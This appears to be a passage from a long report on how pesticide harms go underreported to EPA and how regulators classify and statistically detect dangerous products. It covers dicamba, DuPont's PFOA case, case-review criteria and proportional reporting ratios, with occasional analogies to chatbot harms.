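Financial concerns can also discourage reports. Crop insurance may exclude herbicide drift as a form of pollution. Tindall and colleagues write that during the 2021 drought, growers probably feared a drift complaint would give the insurer a reason to refuse a drought claim. Organic growers worried about losing their certification. Owners of trees killed by Imprelis, however, had an incentive to report because DuPont was paying claims.

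### The Ninth Circuit on dicamba complaints

When EPA extended the dicamba registrations in October 2018, it wrote that the number of incidents might not reflect the damage, because incidents "may be under- or over-reported." Farm and environmental groups challenged the decision, and in June 2020 the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court struck it down along with the registrations of three products.

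Writing for the court in *National Family Farm Coalition v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, Fletcher (2020) found that EPA "purported to be agnostic" about underreporting although the evidence clearly showed it. EPA had written that "others" believed there might be overreporting, but its footnote cited only Monsanto, which made one of the herbicides at issue.

The evidence on the other side was informal but consistent. A professor at Iowa State University surveyed the university's field agronomists in 2018. Most said the state agriculture department heard of less than a quarter of dicamba cases, and none said it heard of a majority. An official in the Indiana state chemist's office estimated that one affected farmer in ten filed a formal complaint. The head of EPA's herbicide branch told an audience in September 2018 that not all damage was reported to the states.

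These are estimates by people who knew the fields, and they concern complaints to state agencies. They make EPA's figure of 1 in 25, which concerns reports to EPA, plausible but do not confirm it. The court did not choose a number or hold that underreporting alone was enough to undo a registration. EPA had also understated two other risks, including the acreage planted with dicamba-tolerant seed, and had ignored three more. The narrower lesson is that a regulator cannot treat a complaint count as neutral if its own records show that most victims do not complain.

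EPA disclosed its 25-fold estimate less than five months after the ruling, in its documents approving dicamba for another five years. It expected new spraying restrictions to control the drift, but in 2021 it received about 3,500 incident reports and saw little change in their number, severity or geographic spread.

In *Growers to EPA* (2021), the American Soybean Association and other farm groups questioned that count, asking whether EPA had counted the same complaint twice and whether anybody had investigated the complaints. The question about double-counting was fair, since Tindall and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule it out. But even a count that includes duplicates and mistakes can miss most of the damage.

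### Estimating the total from two lists

GAO and EPA compared totals from different sources. When the victims' names are available, a method called capture-recapture can give a better estimate. It is named after biologists' practice of catching some fish, marking them, putting them back and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

Suppose that 60 farm workers in a county claimed workers' compensation for a pesticide illness last year, and that 40 called the poison center. Twelve names are on both lists. Of the 40 callers, then, 12 also filed a claim, which is 30%. If the callers are typical of everybody who fell ill, the claims caught 30% of all cases. There were 60 claims, so the total is 60 ÷ 0.30 = 200. The general formula is:

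total = (first list × second list) ÷ names on both = (60 × 40) ÷ 12 = 200

The two lists together contain 88 different people (60 + 40 − 12, since 12 people are on both). About 112 people therefore fell ill without appearing on either list.

The estimate is imprecise when the overlap is small. By the usual formula for small samples, the 95% range here runs from roughly 120 to 265. It also rests on assumptions that real records often break:

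- **Being on one list must not make a person more likely to be on the other.** A doctor who calls the poison center may also tell the patient to file a claim. If there were really 300 cases, independent lists would share only 8 names. Four extra names from such doctors would bring the overlap to 12 and the estimate down to 200, a third too low.
- **Everybody must have some chance of being caught.** Suppose another 100 workers avoid all officials because they fear deportation. The formula still gives 200, and the true total is 300.
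- **The names must match correctly.** If a clerk misses four of the 12 matches because of different spellings, the estimate rises from 200 to 300 although nobody else is ill.
- **Both lists must cover the same thing.** They need the same place, the same period and the same definition of a pesticide illness. People whose illness had another cause would inflate the result.

Serious cases tend to appear on every list, so I would usually read the result as a minimum. An investigator with a third list can test some of these assumptions, but adding more lists won't reveal people who avoid them all.

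EPA cannot match records this way with most of its own data, because aggregate counts and NPIC's summaries contain no names. A state health department with access to medical and compensation records is much better placed to do it. If Congress wanted to know how much pesticide harm goes unreported, it could pay a few states to match their records.

### Harm that companies hear about and do not report

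Dicamba also offers a rare estimate of how much companies leave out. In September 2021, EPA wrote to the manufacturers to remind them of their duty under section 6(a)(2) and list the information it expected. One registrant then produced incident reports that it had not included in its official count. Tindall and colleagues estimated that the company could have left out 20% or more of its incident reports.

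The cause may have been the company's reporting procedure rather than a decision to hide anything. Growers who told a company employee about damage still had to call the company's hotline, and some may not have bothered. Under EPA's rule, an employee's knowledge usually counts as the company's, so a company can break the law without anyone deciding to.

Monsanto's records show why EPA did not want companies to judge the cause before reporting. Monsanto told EPA that it had received 1,002 calls about drift by July 19, 2017, and 468 by the same date in 2018. It evaluated 450 of the 2018 calls and concluded that its product was almost never at fault. It thought evaporation could have been the cause in only eight incidents. It mostly blamed older herbicides sprayed on nearby corn. Fletcher found no support for this in the data, since farmers had sprayed dicamba on corn for decades without many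 complaints, and its use on corn had been falling. Monsanto did disclose the calls, but if the law had let it report only the complaints it believed, EPA might have heard about eight incidents instead of hundreds.

### Imprelis and the size of FIFRA penalties

The reporting allegations over Imprelis concerned 18 late field trial reports, not the complaints about trees. DuPont agreed in 2014 to pay $1.853 million to settle its case with EPA.

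The 18 late reports alone could not have led to a penalty of that size. The maximum was then $7,500 per offense, or $135,000 for all 18. EPA also alleged that DuPont had sold Imprelis 320 times with a label that did not adequately protect other plants. Each sale was a separate offense, which raised the maximum to about $2.5 million. The law firm BCLP (2014) warned clients that a single failure to report could lead to a much larger case in this way.

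That extra threat works only if EPA can show the label was wrong. If a company withholds a worrying study about a product whose label proves adequate, it risks a $7,500 penalty at 2014 rates. That is hardly a deterrent for a large manufacturer, although bad publicity and lawsuits may be.

### PFOA and withheld studies of industrial chemicals

Penalties can be much larger under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which covers industrial chemicals. Section 8(e) requires a company to inform EPA immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk, even if no victim has complained.

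DuPont began using the chemical PFOA for its Teflon products in 1951. In 1981 the company studied pregnant workers and their children and obtained the first direct evidence that PFOA crosses the human placenta. EPA did not learn of this until March 2001, when Robert Bilott, a lawyer suing DuPont over contaminated drinking water, sent it documents from the lawsuit. The documents also indicated that DuPont had known since 1987 that tap water near its West Virginia plant contained more PFOA than the company's guideline allowed.

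EPA's case had eight counts, according to its announcement. Seven were under section 8(e), for not reporting the 1981 data, the water tests, blood tests on two groups of local residents (22 people in all), and three studies on rats. The eighth was for also leaving out the 1981 data when EPA asked for toxicological information under a hazardous-waste permit. DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million, according to a copy of the case record hosted by AI Analytics, and to spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects. The $10.25 million was the largest civil administrative penalty EPA had ever obtained under an environmental law.

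The theoretical maximum was far higher. TSCA allows a penalty for every day of a violation, and almost 20 years of daily penalties for the 1981 data alone came to $183.8 million. In a memo of December 2005, EPA explained why it settled for less:

- A judge might have decided that the missing data had not directly disrupted EPA's work. EPA's penalty policy would then have divided the maximum by 30, to about $6.1 million.
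- A judge might have counted only the last five years before the complaint, which would have left about $16.6 million.
- No administrative judge had ever imposed the full daily maximum for a violation of section 8(e).

So a company should expect a fine much smaller than the one in the statute, even before considering the chance that nobody finds out.

### Reduced penalties for companies that come forward

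Large penalties can also keep old violations hidden. By 1991, companies were telling EPA that they hesitated to search their files for unreported studies because they could owe a fortune in penalties for whatever they found. EPA (1991) did not accept that its reading of the law was at fault, but it offered a one-time Compliance Audit Program. Companies that joined would search their files and submit what they should have reported. Under revised terms, they could pay a fixed penalty for each study without admitting a violation.

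The program later weakened EPA's case against DuPont over PFOA. DuPont had joined the program, and it argued that EPA had waived enforcement over environmental contamination. The judge admitted to "great difficulty making sense" of the program's documents. EPA agreed to limit its penalty for the water tests to the years 1992 to 1996 because it feared it might otherwise recover nothing on that count.

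EPA made a similar bargain with the electronics company Hewlett-Packard. EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results* describes a settlement in which the company agreed to audit its other facilities, and EPA limited its liability for whatever the audit found to $600,000. The audit led to nine reports under section 8(e). EPA believed each would have been a million-dollar case without the limit. The chemical industry's trade association then asked for a coordinated effort, and companies disclosed over 10,000 violations of a different duty, the requirement to give notice of chemical exports. Admitting a missed export notice is less embarrassing than admitting an unreported study that found harm in rats, so this number does not show how many health studies companies would volunteer.

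In May 2006, a few months after the PFOA settlement, DuPont disclosed to EPA that it had failed to submit 176 toxicity studies on rats, according to the Center for Public Integrity. EPA decided that 57 of them, about a third, contained information that the company should have reported.

In the PFOA, Hewlett-Packard and rat-study cases, EPA learned of the missing material from the company or an opponent's lawyer, not by inspecting files. The cases show that large companies withhold reportable information, sometimes for decades, but not how often, because the record leaves out companies whose withholding never came to light.

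### What a reporting duty can fix

A clear duty to report probably increases the number of reports. GAO's count for 1992 to 1995 averages about 4,300 a year. Under the 1997 rule, registrants reported an average of 107,798 incidents a year from 2013 to 2015, about 25 times as many. Some of the increase is an artifact of counting, because EPA's earlier system sometimes recorded many similar incidents as one. The number of products and users has also changed. The gain in detailed information was much smaller, since companies individually described only 6,858 incidents a year, about 60% more than the earlier total.

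Better compliance by manufacturers would do little to uncover harm that victims never report. An estimated 4 in 100 dicamba incidents reach EPA. If all those reports come through manufacturers, and manufacturers leave out a fifth of what they should send, perfect compliance would raise the figure only to 5 in 100. The other 95 incidents would involve farmers who told nobody with a duty to report, and the same would be true of people who follow a chatbot's bad advice and never mention it. To learn of these cases, a regulator has to give people a reason to complain, such as compensation, or go out and look for the harm.

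Extending the duty to doctors would help, but only to a limited extent. A quarter of California's rural physicians were unaware that the state required them to report, and most of the states that require reports cannot investigate them properly.

A duty to report also does not require the regulator to review what it receives. In 1991 a railroad accident spilled a large amount of the pesticide metam-sodium into the Sacramento River. The registrant had given EPA studies of its health and environmental effects four years earlier. According to GAO's *EPA Lacks Assurance That All Adverse Effects Data Have Been Reviewed* (1991), EPA did not review them until after the spill, so it could not warn pregnant women and workers near the river. More reports would have added to EPA's backlog of unreviewed studies.

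EPA can still act without learning of most cases. After two people died when they entered buildings treated with the fumigant methyl bromide, EPA required a longer wait before anyone goes back in. Two deaths were enough because the cause was fairly obvious. Underreporting is a bigger problem when the harm is common and mild, or when EPA needs to know how often it occurs.

Some people argue that a reporting duty discourages companies from recording harm because they fear lawsuits. Anyone who sues can use a company's complaint log, and under section 6(a)(2) its entries become reports that the public can usually obtain. A cautious lawyer might advise the company to write down little and ask few questions. The pesticide rule makes this possible because it does not require companies to look for harm.

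I find the incentive believable, but the evidence for it is thin. The closest evidence is what companies told EPA before the 1991 audit program, but that concerned government penalties and old studies, and the companies stood to gain from lower penalties. Good records can also protect a company, for instance by showing that a customer ignored the label. In the PFOA case, a lawsuit uncovered data that had gone unreported for almost 20 years despite the reporting duty.

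Congress could bar plaintiffs from using incident reports in court. That would reduce companies' fear of reporting, but it might also weaken the lawsuits that expose withheld data. It seems better to require companies to log every complaint, whoever in the company receives it, and to let EPA compare the log with the reports. An inspector could then notice if a fifth of the complaints had gone unreported, without waiting for a lawyer to send the documents.

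## How case reviews decide whether a pesticide caused the harm

Companies must report an incident even if they haven't established its cause, and EPA does not routinely check the cause afterwards. When a person falls ill, a state agency often judges whether a pesticide was the cause. The main systems for making this judgment sort cases into classes by the strength of the evidence, rather than giving a yes or no.

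### The SENSOR-Pesticides criteria

The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, set up the SENSOR-Pesticides program in 1987. State staff gather reports from poison centers, doctors, workers' compensation files and other agencies, and in some states they try to interview the victims. Twelve states took part between 2007 and 2011 (Calvert, Beckman and colleagues, 2016, *Acute Occupational Pesticide-Related Illness and Injury*).

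All of them use the same definition of a case. Under CDC's *Case Definition for Acute Pesticide-Related Illness and Injury Cases*, published by NIOSH's parent agency, reviewers answer three questions:

- Did the exposure happen? The best score needs objective evidence, such as pesticide residue on leaves or clothing, or a patient who responds to an antidote. The victim's own account, a witness or the sprayer's written records earn the second-best score.
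- Did the person fall ill? The best score needs at least two new signs or abnormal test results from a health professional. A sign is something an examiner can observe, such as a rash, while a symptom is something the patient feels, such as nausea. Two symptoms earn the second-best score, and so does a doctor's diagnosis without further details. One symptom alone is not enough.
- Does the illness fit the pesticide? Reviewers compare the dose, the symptoms and the timing with what toxicologists know about the product.

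| Class | Evidence of exposure | Evidence of illness | Fit with known toxicology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definite | Objective | Objective | Yes |
| Probable | Objective for one of the two | Reported only for the other | Yes |
| Possible | Reported only | Reported only | Yes |
| Suspicious | Either kind | Either kind | Too little known to judge |

Cases classed as suspicious often involve fairly new pesticides. Reviewers class a case as unlikely if the illness does not fit the exposure, for example because it began before the spraying, and as unrelated if they find definite evidence of another cause.

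In definite, probable and possible cases alike, the illness must fit the pesticide's known effects. The categories differ in how well the exposure and illness are documented, so a possible case may be a typical poisoning that nobody confirmed.

Even in a case classified as definite, the pesticide may not have caused the harm. Suppose a worker with residue on his shirt has red eyes and a wheeze caused by hay fever. If the pesticide can irritate the eyes and airways, and nobody finds out about the hay fever, the case counts as definite.

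### One orchard worker through the criteria

In 2023 a plane sprayed a field in California about 1,400 feet from 40 people working in a cherry orchard. Rosatelli, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Summary of Results from the California Pesticide Illness Surveillance Program*, report that 33 of them noticed a smell and four felt droplets. Twenty-one developed symptoms, and 13 of those sought medical care. The pilot had not checked the area before he started. Foliage samples contained the active ingredients he had sprayed.

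Suppose one of the 13 saw a doctor, who recorded red eyes and wheezing that began after the spraying, and suppose the products can cause both. (The doctor's findings are invented, but the foliage result is real.) The case is definite under the SENSOR criteria because the residue is objective evidence of exposure, the doctor's findings are objective evidence of illness, and the illness is consistent with the exposure.

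Without the foliage samples, the only evidence of exposure would be what the worker and the pilot say, so the case would drop to probable. It would stay definite, however, if a clinician described two effects that CDC lists as characteristic of particular pesticides, at least one of them a sign. That description itself counts as objective evidence of exposure.

If the worker had not gone to a doctor either, his case would rank only as "possible," although he would be just as ill. The cases of the eight sick workers who did not seek care could rank no higher than "probable," even with the foliage results.

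### California's classes and EPA's wildlife scale

California takes part in SENSOR but has its own program, which reviews illness from farm, household and workplace pesticides. County agricultural commissioners investigate each case and can collect samples. State epidemiologists then classify the case after reading the investigation and the medical records. The California Department of Pesticide Regulation's *Pesticide Illness Surveillance Program (PISP) Data Dictionary* (2022) defines a definite case as one with both medical and physical evidence. In a probable case, one of the two is inconclusive or unavailable, and in a possible case both are.

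California's scheme looks almost the same as SENSOR's, but it includes "exposure history" in its examples of physical evidence, so a good account of what happened may count for more there. California also classifies an illness as "indirect" when it comes from following the rules rather than from the chemical, such as heat stress in protective clothing. A regulator would want to know about such cases because the remedy might be a different label.

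EPA has a separate scale for harm to wildlife and plants. EPA's *Guidance for Using Incident Data in Evaluating Listed and Non-listed Species*, issued in 2011, gives five levels of certainty:

- 4, highly probable: residue tests or other reliable evidence confirm the cause, or the circumstances strongly support it in light of the pesticide's toxicity or earlier incidents.
- 3, probable: the circumstances and the pesticide's properties point to it, but confirmation is missing.
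- 2, possible: the pesticide could be the cause, but other explanations are at least as plausible.
- 1, unlikely: the evidence points to something else but is not conclusive.
- 0, unrelated: there is conclusive evidence of another cause.

EPA and SENSOR define "possible" differently, so their counts of possible cases can't meaningfully be added together. A possible case on EPA's scale has a serious rival explanation, whereas a possible SENSOR case may have none. In its records on the fungicide chlorothalonil, EPA rated a 1984 fish kill at a golf course as possible because the course had used four products and nobody supplied test results. It rated another fish kill, which followed an accidental spill of a single product, as probable, although nobody had tested the fish for the fungicide.

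### The kinds of evidence

Timing can rule a pesticide out, but it cannot prove that the pesticide caused an illness. SENSOR covers people who fall ill within seconds to hours of exposure. Many researchers use an international definition that allows 48 hours. *Worldwide unintentional acute pesticide poisonings* (2026) explains that a short window misses slow symptoms, while a long one includes headaches and nausea that have other causes.

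Reviewers seldom know the dose and usually infer it from the circumstances. In another California case from 2023, people in a school parking lot noticed a rubbery smell while a farmer's equipment sprayed herbicide half a mile away. Nineteen students developed symptoms such as headaches and itchy eyes. Swabs taken at the school found no herbicide, yet California counted all 19 as associated with pesticide exposure. CDC's definition also covers illness from an unpleasant odor. That is reasonable, since the children did feel ill, but it means a confirmed case does not always show that a chemical poisoned someone.

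Laboratory tests can provide firmer evidence. Some insecticides block cholinesterase, an enzyme that nerves need, and a blood test can detect the drop in its activity. Washington State requires this monitoring for some workers who handle pesticides. Tests can also detect pesticides on clothing. After a helicopter sprayed an almond orchard near two California children, a clothing sample tested positive for the active ingredients.

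Recovery after exposure stops is weak evidence that a pesticide caused the symptoms, because most coughs and headaches go away anyway. In August 2023 a plane sprayed a Michigan field an estimated 12 to 50 yards from men installing solar panels. Eight of them went to an emergency department that day. TenHarmsel, Harduar Morano and Rosenman (2025) report in *Solar Panel Installation Workers Exposed to Pesticides During Two Agricultural Applications* that four had recovered by the time they left the hospital, and all but one within five weeks. The last man had new asthma. His failure to recover does not rule out the spray as the cause, because an injury can outlast the exposure. CDC's criteria count a response to an antidote as evidence, but not recovery in itself.

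The evidence that a pesticide caused an illness is stronger if the illness returns when exposure resumes, since a coincidence would have to happen twice. Investigators can't ethically expose a sick worker again to test this, though they can at least replay a prompt to a chatbot. California records whether a patient had similar symptoms after similar earlier exposures, but classifies this as a condition that makes a person unusually susceptible rather than as evidence of cause.

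Similar cases also help. One headache in an orchard is weak evidence, but 21 sick people out of 40 are hard to explain by chance, though some may have felt ill partly from worry after smelling the spray and watching others get sick. On EPA's wildlife scale, earlier incidents count toward the highest level of certainty. CDC's reviewers can use two or more published case series to show that an illness is consistent with a pesticide's effects. Neither approach requires reviewers to calculate a rate of harm across many reports.

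Finally, reviewers have to consider other explanations. EPA's wildlife guidance includes an invented example with nine fish kills linked to "Chem X". In eight of them, other chemicals highly toxic to fish were present and were the more likely cause. The ninth happened three and a half weeks after somebody treated a nearby field, and Chem X is not very toxic to fish. EPA reasons that Chem X probably killed these fish indirectly, by damaging the water plants and so changing the water. This takes judgement, and reviewers can disagree about the same product, as three did over the Seresto flea collar.

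### How many cases are definite

California's latest figures cover 2023. *Pesticide Illness and Injury Surveillance in Michigan* (TenHarmsel, Harduar Morano and Rosenman, 2025) gives totals for 2001 to 2024 for Michigan, another SENSOR state. The percentages leave out cases that the reviewers rejected or could not classify.

| Class | California, 2023 | Michigan, 2001–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Definite | 82 (8%) | 504 (11%) |
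| Probable | 785 (76%) | 922 (19%) |
| Possible | 160 (16%) | 3,253 (68%) |
| Suspicious | No such class | 95 (2%) |
| Total | 1,027 | 4,774 |

The share of California cases rated definite varies from year to year. In the previous edition, Rosatelli, Ali and colleagues (2025) found 120 definite cases out of 1,041, or 12%.

Reviewers can classify a case as definite only if someone collects leaves or clothing while the residue is still there and a clinician examines the patient while the signs are still visible. Often neither happens. Calvert and colleagues note that doctors rarely run even the diagnostic tests that exist. In May 2024, a tractor sprayed weedkiller about five feet from another group of solar workers in Michigan. Two men fell ill, and one waited two days before going to a hospital. The state agriculture department can test plants and clothing for drift if someone reports it soon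 enough, but it received no complaint.

The most common classification is "probable" in California and "possible" in Michigan. The classification probably depends a good deal on how much effort the state puts into investigating. California sends out county investigators, while Michigan cannot afford to interview people who fell ill outside work. Within Michigan, 15% of confirmed work cases are classified as "definite", compared with 8% of the others, although the kinds of exposure differ too.

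A low share of definite cases also does not mean that most reports are false. California reviewed 1,621 cases for 2023. It lacked the information to judge 275 of them, and another 172 involved people with no symptoms. Reviewers attributed the illness to something else, firmly or tentatively, in only 139 cases, about 9%. The program normally requires symptoms and an evaluation by a health care provider before it reviews a case, so raw complaints to a company would probably include more mistakes.

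### Where case review breaks down

The most basic problem is that the symptoms are common. In a British study, *Pesticide-related illness reported to and diagnosed in Primary Care*, 71 of the 86 family doctors who answered a questionnaire said they had judged a possible case from the patient's symptoms or recent activities. Very few had specifically discussed pesticides with the patient. The researchers also expected that patients would not know or accurately remember which chemicals they had used. American poison centers face a similar difficulty over the phone. EPA's *Reported Pesticide Incidents* describes a child found holding a pesticide container. The child may not have touched the contents, but the call counts as an incident if the symptoms, dose and timing seem consistent with exposure.

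When symptoms are this vague, the choice of criteria can more than triple the share of people counted as poisoned. *Acute Pesticide Poisoning in Tobacco Farming, According to Different Criteria* applied several criteria to the same 492 farmers, including self-reported symptoms, a medical diagnosis and a toxicologist's judgement. The share counted as poisoned ranged from 4.3% to 14.2%.

Exposure to several products at once makes it harder to tell which one caused the harm. About half of California's farm cases in 2023 involved a combination of different types of pesticide. Products also contain solvents and other ingredients that investigators can almost never identify, according to Calvert and colleagues. EPA's *Proposed Data Elements for Pesticide Incidents* (2015) would have had the agency rate its certainty separately for each active ingredient and explain its reasons. For wildlife, EPA's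 reviewers may assume that the most toxic chemical present was the likelier cause. That is a sensible first guess, but it could repeatedly clear a less toxic product that does harm in combination. A Michigan cleaner's lungs became inflamed after she used bleach together with a toilet bowl cleaner. Blaming one of the two products would not explain her illness, because the danger came from using them together.

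Misuse complicates the regulator's response more than the judgment about cause. If a man returns to a fogged house too early and the mist makes him ill, the pesticide caused his illness, but it is less clear what the regulator should do about it. California found that a safety violation contributed to 59% of the episodes it linked to pesticides in 2023. In 8%, people fell ill although everybody had apparently followed the rules, and in the rest, the violation was irrelevant or the facts were unclear. Under EPA guidance, wildlife assessors can normally leave out deliberate misuse, such as poisoned bait, and can often leave out accidental misuse, but they should still point out repeated misuse.

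Self-harm cases can distort estimates of how dangerous a product is in ordinary use. Of the 25 people hospitalized in California's 2023 cases, 14 had swallowed a pesticide and acknowledged self-harm, and one of them died. Calvert and colleagues excluded cases with suicidal or homicidal intent from their count. This exclusion works for pesticides because the product did not give the person the idea. A chatbot conversation may have contributed to the intent, so excluding self-harm could remove some of the most important cases.

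Case reviews can almost never link a pesticide to an illness that appears years later. *Developing a Comprehensive Pesticide Health Effects Tracking System for an Urban Setting*, on New York City's approach, notes that surveillance is in effect limited to nearly immediate toxic effects. A cancer that appears 20 years after exposure usually looks like any other cancer of its type. By then the residue is gone, and the patient may have used dozens of other products.

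Population studies get around this by comparing groups. Suppose researchers follow 10,000 farm workers who sprayed a certain fungicide and 10,000 similar workers who did not. After 20 years, 150 of the sprayers and 100 of the others have a particular cancer. If the groups are otherwise alike, spraying accounts for about 50 extra cases, a third of those among the sprayers:

(150 − 100) ÷ 150 = 1/3

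No doctor could tell which of the 150 sprayers would have stayed healthy without the fungicide. A reviewer who took the cases one at a time might reasonably find each one inconclusive and so miss the 50 extra cancers. Comparing groups can also mislead, because the sprayers may smoke more or use other chemicals, so researchers have to measure such differences and adjust for them. Incident reports can hardly reveal this kind of harm, so detecting it depends largely on the part of EPA's rule that makes companies hand over population studies even when they doubt the correlation.

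## How statistics on the reports reveal a dangerous product

An analyst looking for a signal that a product may be dangerous compares its reports with those for other products, rather than reviewing one victim's case at a time.

### Counts and rates

The Center for Biological Diversity's *EPA Makes Pesticide Incident Reports Publicly Available for First Time* (2023) gives totals from ten years of EPA data. The insecticide imidacloprid had 192,248 incidents, about 27 times as many as the weedkiller glyphosate, which had 7,136. Most of the imidacloprid incidents involved domestic animals, because the chemical is common in flea treatments. The counts for harm to people were almost equal, at 4,423 for imidacloprid and 4,412 for glyphosate. Even these counts are hard to interpret, because people are exposed to the two chemicals in different ways. Glyphosate is the most widely used pesticide in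 the country, but farmers spray much of it on fields with few people nearby, while flea treatments go on pets that children hug.

Counting victims instead of incidents can also mislead by giving too much weight to a single event. *The agro-enabled urban revolution, pesticides, politics, and popular culture* looked at 275 wildlife incidents that EPA recorded from 1981 to 2014. Sodium hydroxide caused the most bird deaths, but all 40,000 occurred in one event. Organophosphates, a class of insecticides, were the confirmed or suspected cause of 171 incidents and 9,123 bird deaths. A regulator would learn more from the organophosphate incidents because they keep happening.

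Dividing the number of reports by sales helps a great deal. In 2009, EPA noticed more reports about spot-on flea treatments, which owners drip onto a pet's skin. Merial, the maker of Frontline, replied that reports about its product had stayed low relative to sales since 1996, according to Veterinary Practice News' *Flea, Tick Products Draw EPA Scrutiny*. Merial and EPA could both have been right if sales had also risen.

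EPA then obtained sales figures. Companies sold 270 million doses in 2008, according to the trade magazine Happi. Pet Poison Helpline, a veterinary advice service, puts the overall rate at about 16 incidents per 100,000 applications, which would mean about 43,000 incidents. Happi printed the rate as 0.00016% per dose, which would mean only 432. That is almost certainly a mistake, since 16 in 100,000 is 0.016%.

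Rates per unit sold can also mislead when products last for different lengths of time. Suppose a monthly spot-on harms one dog in 10,000 per dose, and a year-long collar harms six in 10,000. The collar looks six times as dangerous per unit sold. But a dog on the spot-on gets 12 doses a year, so over a year the collar is about half as dangerous.

A fixed limit on the rate can therefore treat products unequally. Canada refused to register the Seresto flea collar because it had more than one incident per 10,000 collars sold, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Needs to Determine Whether Seresto Pet Collars Pose an Unreasonable Risk* (2024). The average spot-on treatment in the United States had 1.6 incidents per 10,000 doses in 2008, so it would have failed the same test.

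### The proportional reporting ratio

Drug regulators often do not know how many people took a medicine. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) describes a method that needs only the reports. The analyst divides the share of a product's reports that concern a particular harm by the same share for all other products.

In this invented example, the harm is seizures:

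| | Seizures | Other harms | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product X | a = 30 | b = 270 | 300 |
| All other products | c = 100 | d = 4,900 | 5,000 |

PRR = [a/(a+b)] ÷ [c/(c+d)] = (30/300) ÷ (100/5,000) = 0.10 ÷ 0.02 = 5

If seizures made up the usual 2% of reports about Product X, there would be six seizure reports. There are 30, five times as many.

Evans and colleagues counted a result as a signal if there were at least three cases, the ratio was at least 2, and chi-squared was at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, and here it is about 76. A value of 4 or more occurs by chance slightly less than once in 20 tries. Checking 1,000 pairs of product and symptom will produce dozens of values that high by chance, which is one reason to look at the cases behind each signal.

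The method produced 481 signals when tried on 15 new drugs that had attracted many reports in Britain. On further evaluation, 70% were side effects that doctors already knew about, and 13% probably came from the patient's underlying disease. The other 17%, about 80 signals, needed more investigation. So the method finds real side effects, but people who understand the medicine still have to do a lot of work to evaluate the signals.

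The ratio works without sales figures because sales cancel out. If Product X had ten times as many users, it would have about 300 seizure reports out of 3,000, which is still 10%. General underreporting cancels too. If half as many users reported each kind of harm, there would be 15 seizure reports out of 150, which is also 10%.

However, the ratio does not measure risk, because it ignores sales. Suppose the other products together sold 10 million units. If Product X sold 100,000, it had 3 seizure reports per 10,000 units against 0.1 for the others, a rate 30 times as high. If Product X also sold 10 million, it had 0.03 per 10,000, less than a third of the others' rate. The ratio is 5 in both cases. A product that causes every kind of harm ten times as often as the others would have a ratio of 1 for each kind and would not be flagged.

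EPA doesn't require companies to report minor skin irritation if a household product's label warns of it, and this exemption could distort the ratio further. Suppose 150 of the 300 reports about Product X were of minor rashes, and the company adds a warning to the label and stops reporting them. Seizures are now 30 of 150 reports, and the ratio doubles to 10 even though the number of seizures hasn't changed.

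A notorious product can also hide another product's signal. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* explains this problem, which drug researchers call masking. Suppose the comparison group gains a product with 1,000 seizure reports out of 2,000. Seizures then rise to 16% of the group's reports, and the ratio for Product X drops from 5 to 0.6. An analyst who notices the notorious product can fix this by leaving it out of the comparison group.

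### Whether anyone uses it for pesticides

EPA has planned to use a close relative of the ratio for one kind of product. EPA's *Pet Spot-On Enhanced Reporting Implementation* (2018) sets out four steps for spot-on treatments:

1. Describe the aggregate counts.
2. Calculate a reporting odds ratio, (a/b) ÷ (c/d), which is 5.4 for Product X. EPA expected to compare deaths, or deaths and major injuries, for each product with those for all the others, separately for each species.
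3. Use sales data to compare the rates of these harms.
4. Read the individual cases and consider what caused them.

It makes sense to run the calculations first, since they take little effort and EPA's few veterinary experts can use them to choose which cases to read. EPA described the signals they produce as hypotheses that cannot replace a veterinarian's judgement.

The main obstacle was the quality of the data. EPA had been collecting detailed reports on spot-ons for years but could not analyze them meaningfully because companies used different terms and formats. Five companies then tested a standard template on their 2016 reports, and EPA found that it worked. A regulator that wants to compare products should set a standard reporting form before the reports arrive.

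In 2024 the Inspector General found that EPA still had no measurable standard for deciding when a pet product was too dangerous. It pointed out that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates flea pills, uses this kind of analysis on reports about animal drugs. EPA generally agreed to adopt a standard and set a target date of December 2025. Nobody appears to have published a similar analysis of EPA's reports about people.

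### Unequal reporting

A rate based on sales can still give a false signal if the users of one product complain more than the users of another. Suppose two products each have a million users and harm 10 in every 10,000:

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of harms reported | 1 in 5 | 1 in 25 |
| Reports | 200 | 40 |
| Reports per 10,000 users | 2 | 0.4 |

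Product A looks five times as dangerous, though the two are equally safe. If Product B harmed 40 users in 10,000, it would produce 160 reports and still look safer than A. Gaps this large are realistic, since EPA's estimates of underreporting range from a factor of four for rodent poisons to 25 for dicamba. A product may attract more complaints just because its package has a large, clear phone number, so a careful company can look dangerous.

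The proportional reporting ratio would avoid this error if users of A were more willing to report every kind of harm, but not if they were more willing to report only one kind. If a rumor about seizures doubled the seizure reports about Product X from 30 to 60, the ratio would rise from 5 to 9.

Comparisons between countries are even less reliable. Health Canada's *Report on Pesticide Incidents for 2018-2020* counts 5,653 reports in three years, or about 1,900 a year, while American companies reported over 100,000 incidents a year from 2013 to 2015. The United States has about nine times as many people, so it had about six times as many reports per person. The two governments count differently and have different rules, so the higher rate doesn't show that American pesticides are more dangerous.

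### New products

Analysts often expect a surge of reports about a new product. In 1984 Weber found that British reports about a class of painkillers peaked at the end of a drug's second year and then fell. British doctors had instructions to watch new drugs closely for two years, which may explain the timing. Reports of mild reactions fell, while reports of serious ones stayed fairly constant. If this *Weber effect* were general, a new product would look more dangerous than an equally safe old one.

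The evidence that reports generally rise and then decline is weak. *The Weber Effect* (Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues, 2014) examined 334,984 reports about 62 drugs that FDA had approved between 2006 and 2010. Reports typically rose for about three quarters and then stayed level. Of the 42 drugs with enough data to test for a later decline, only six clearly showed one.

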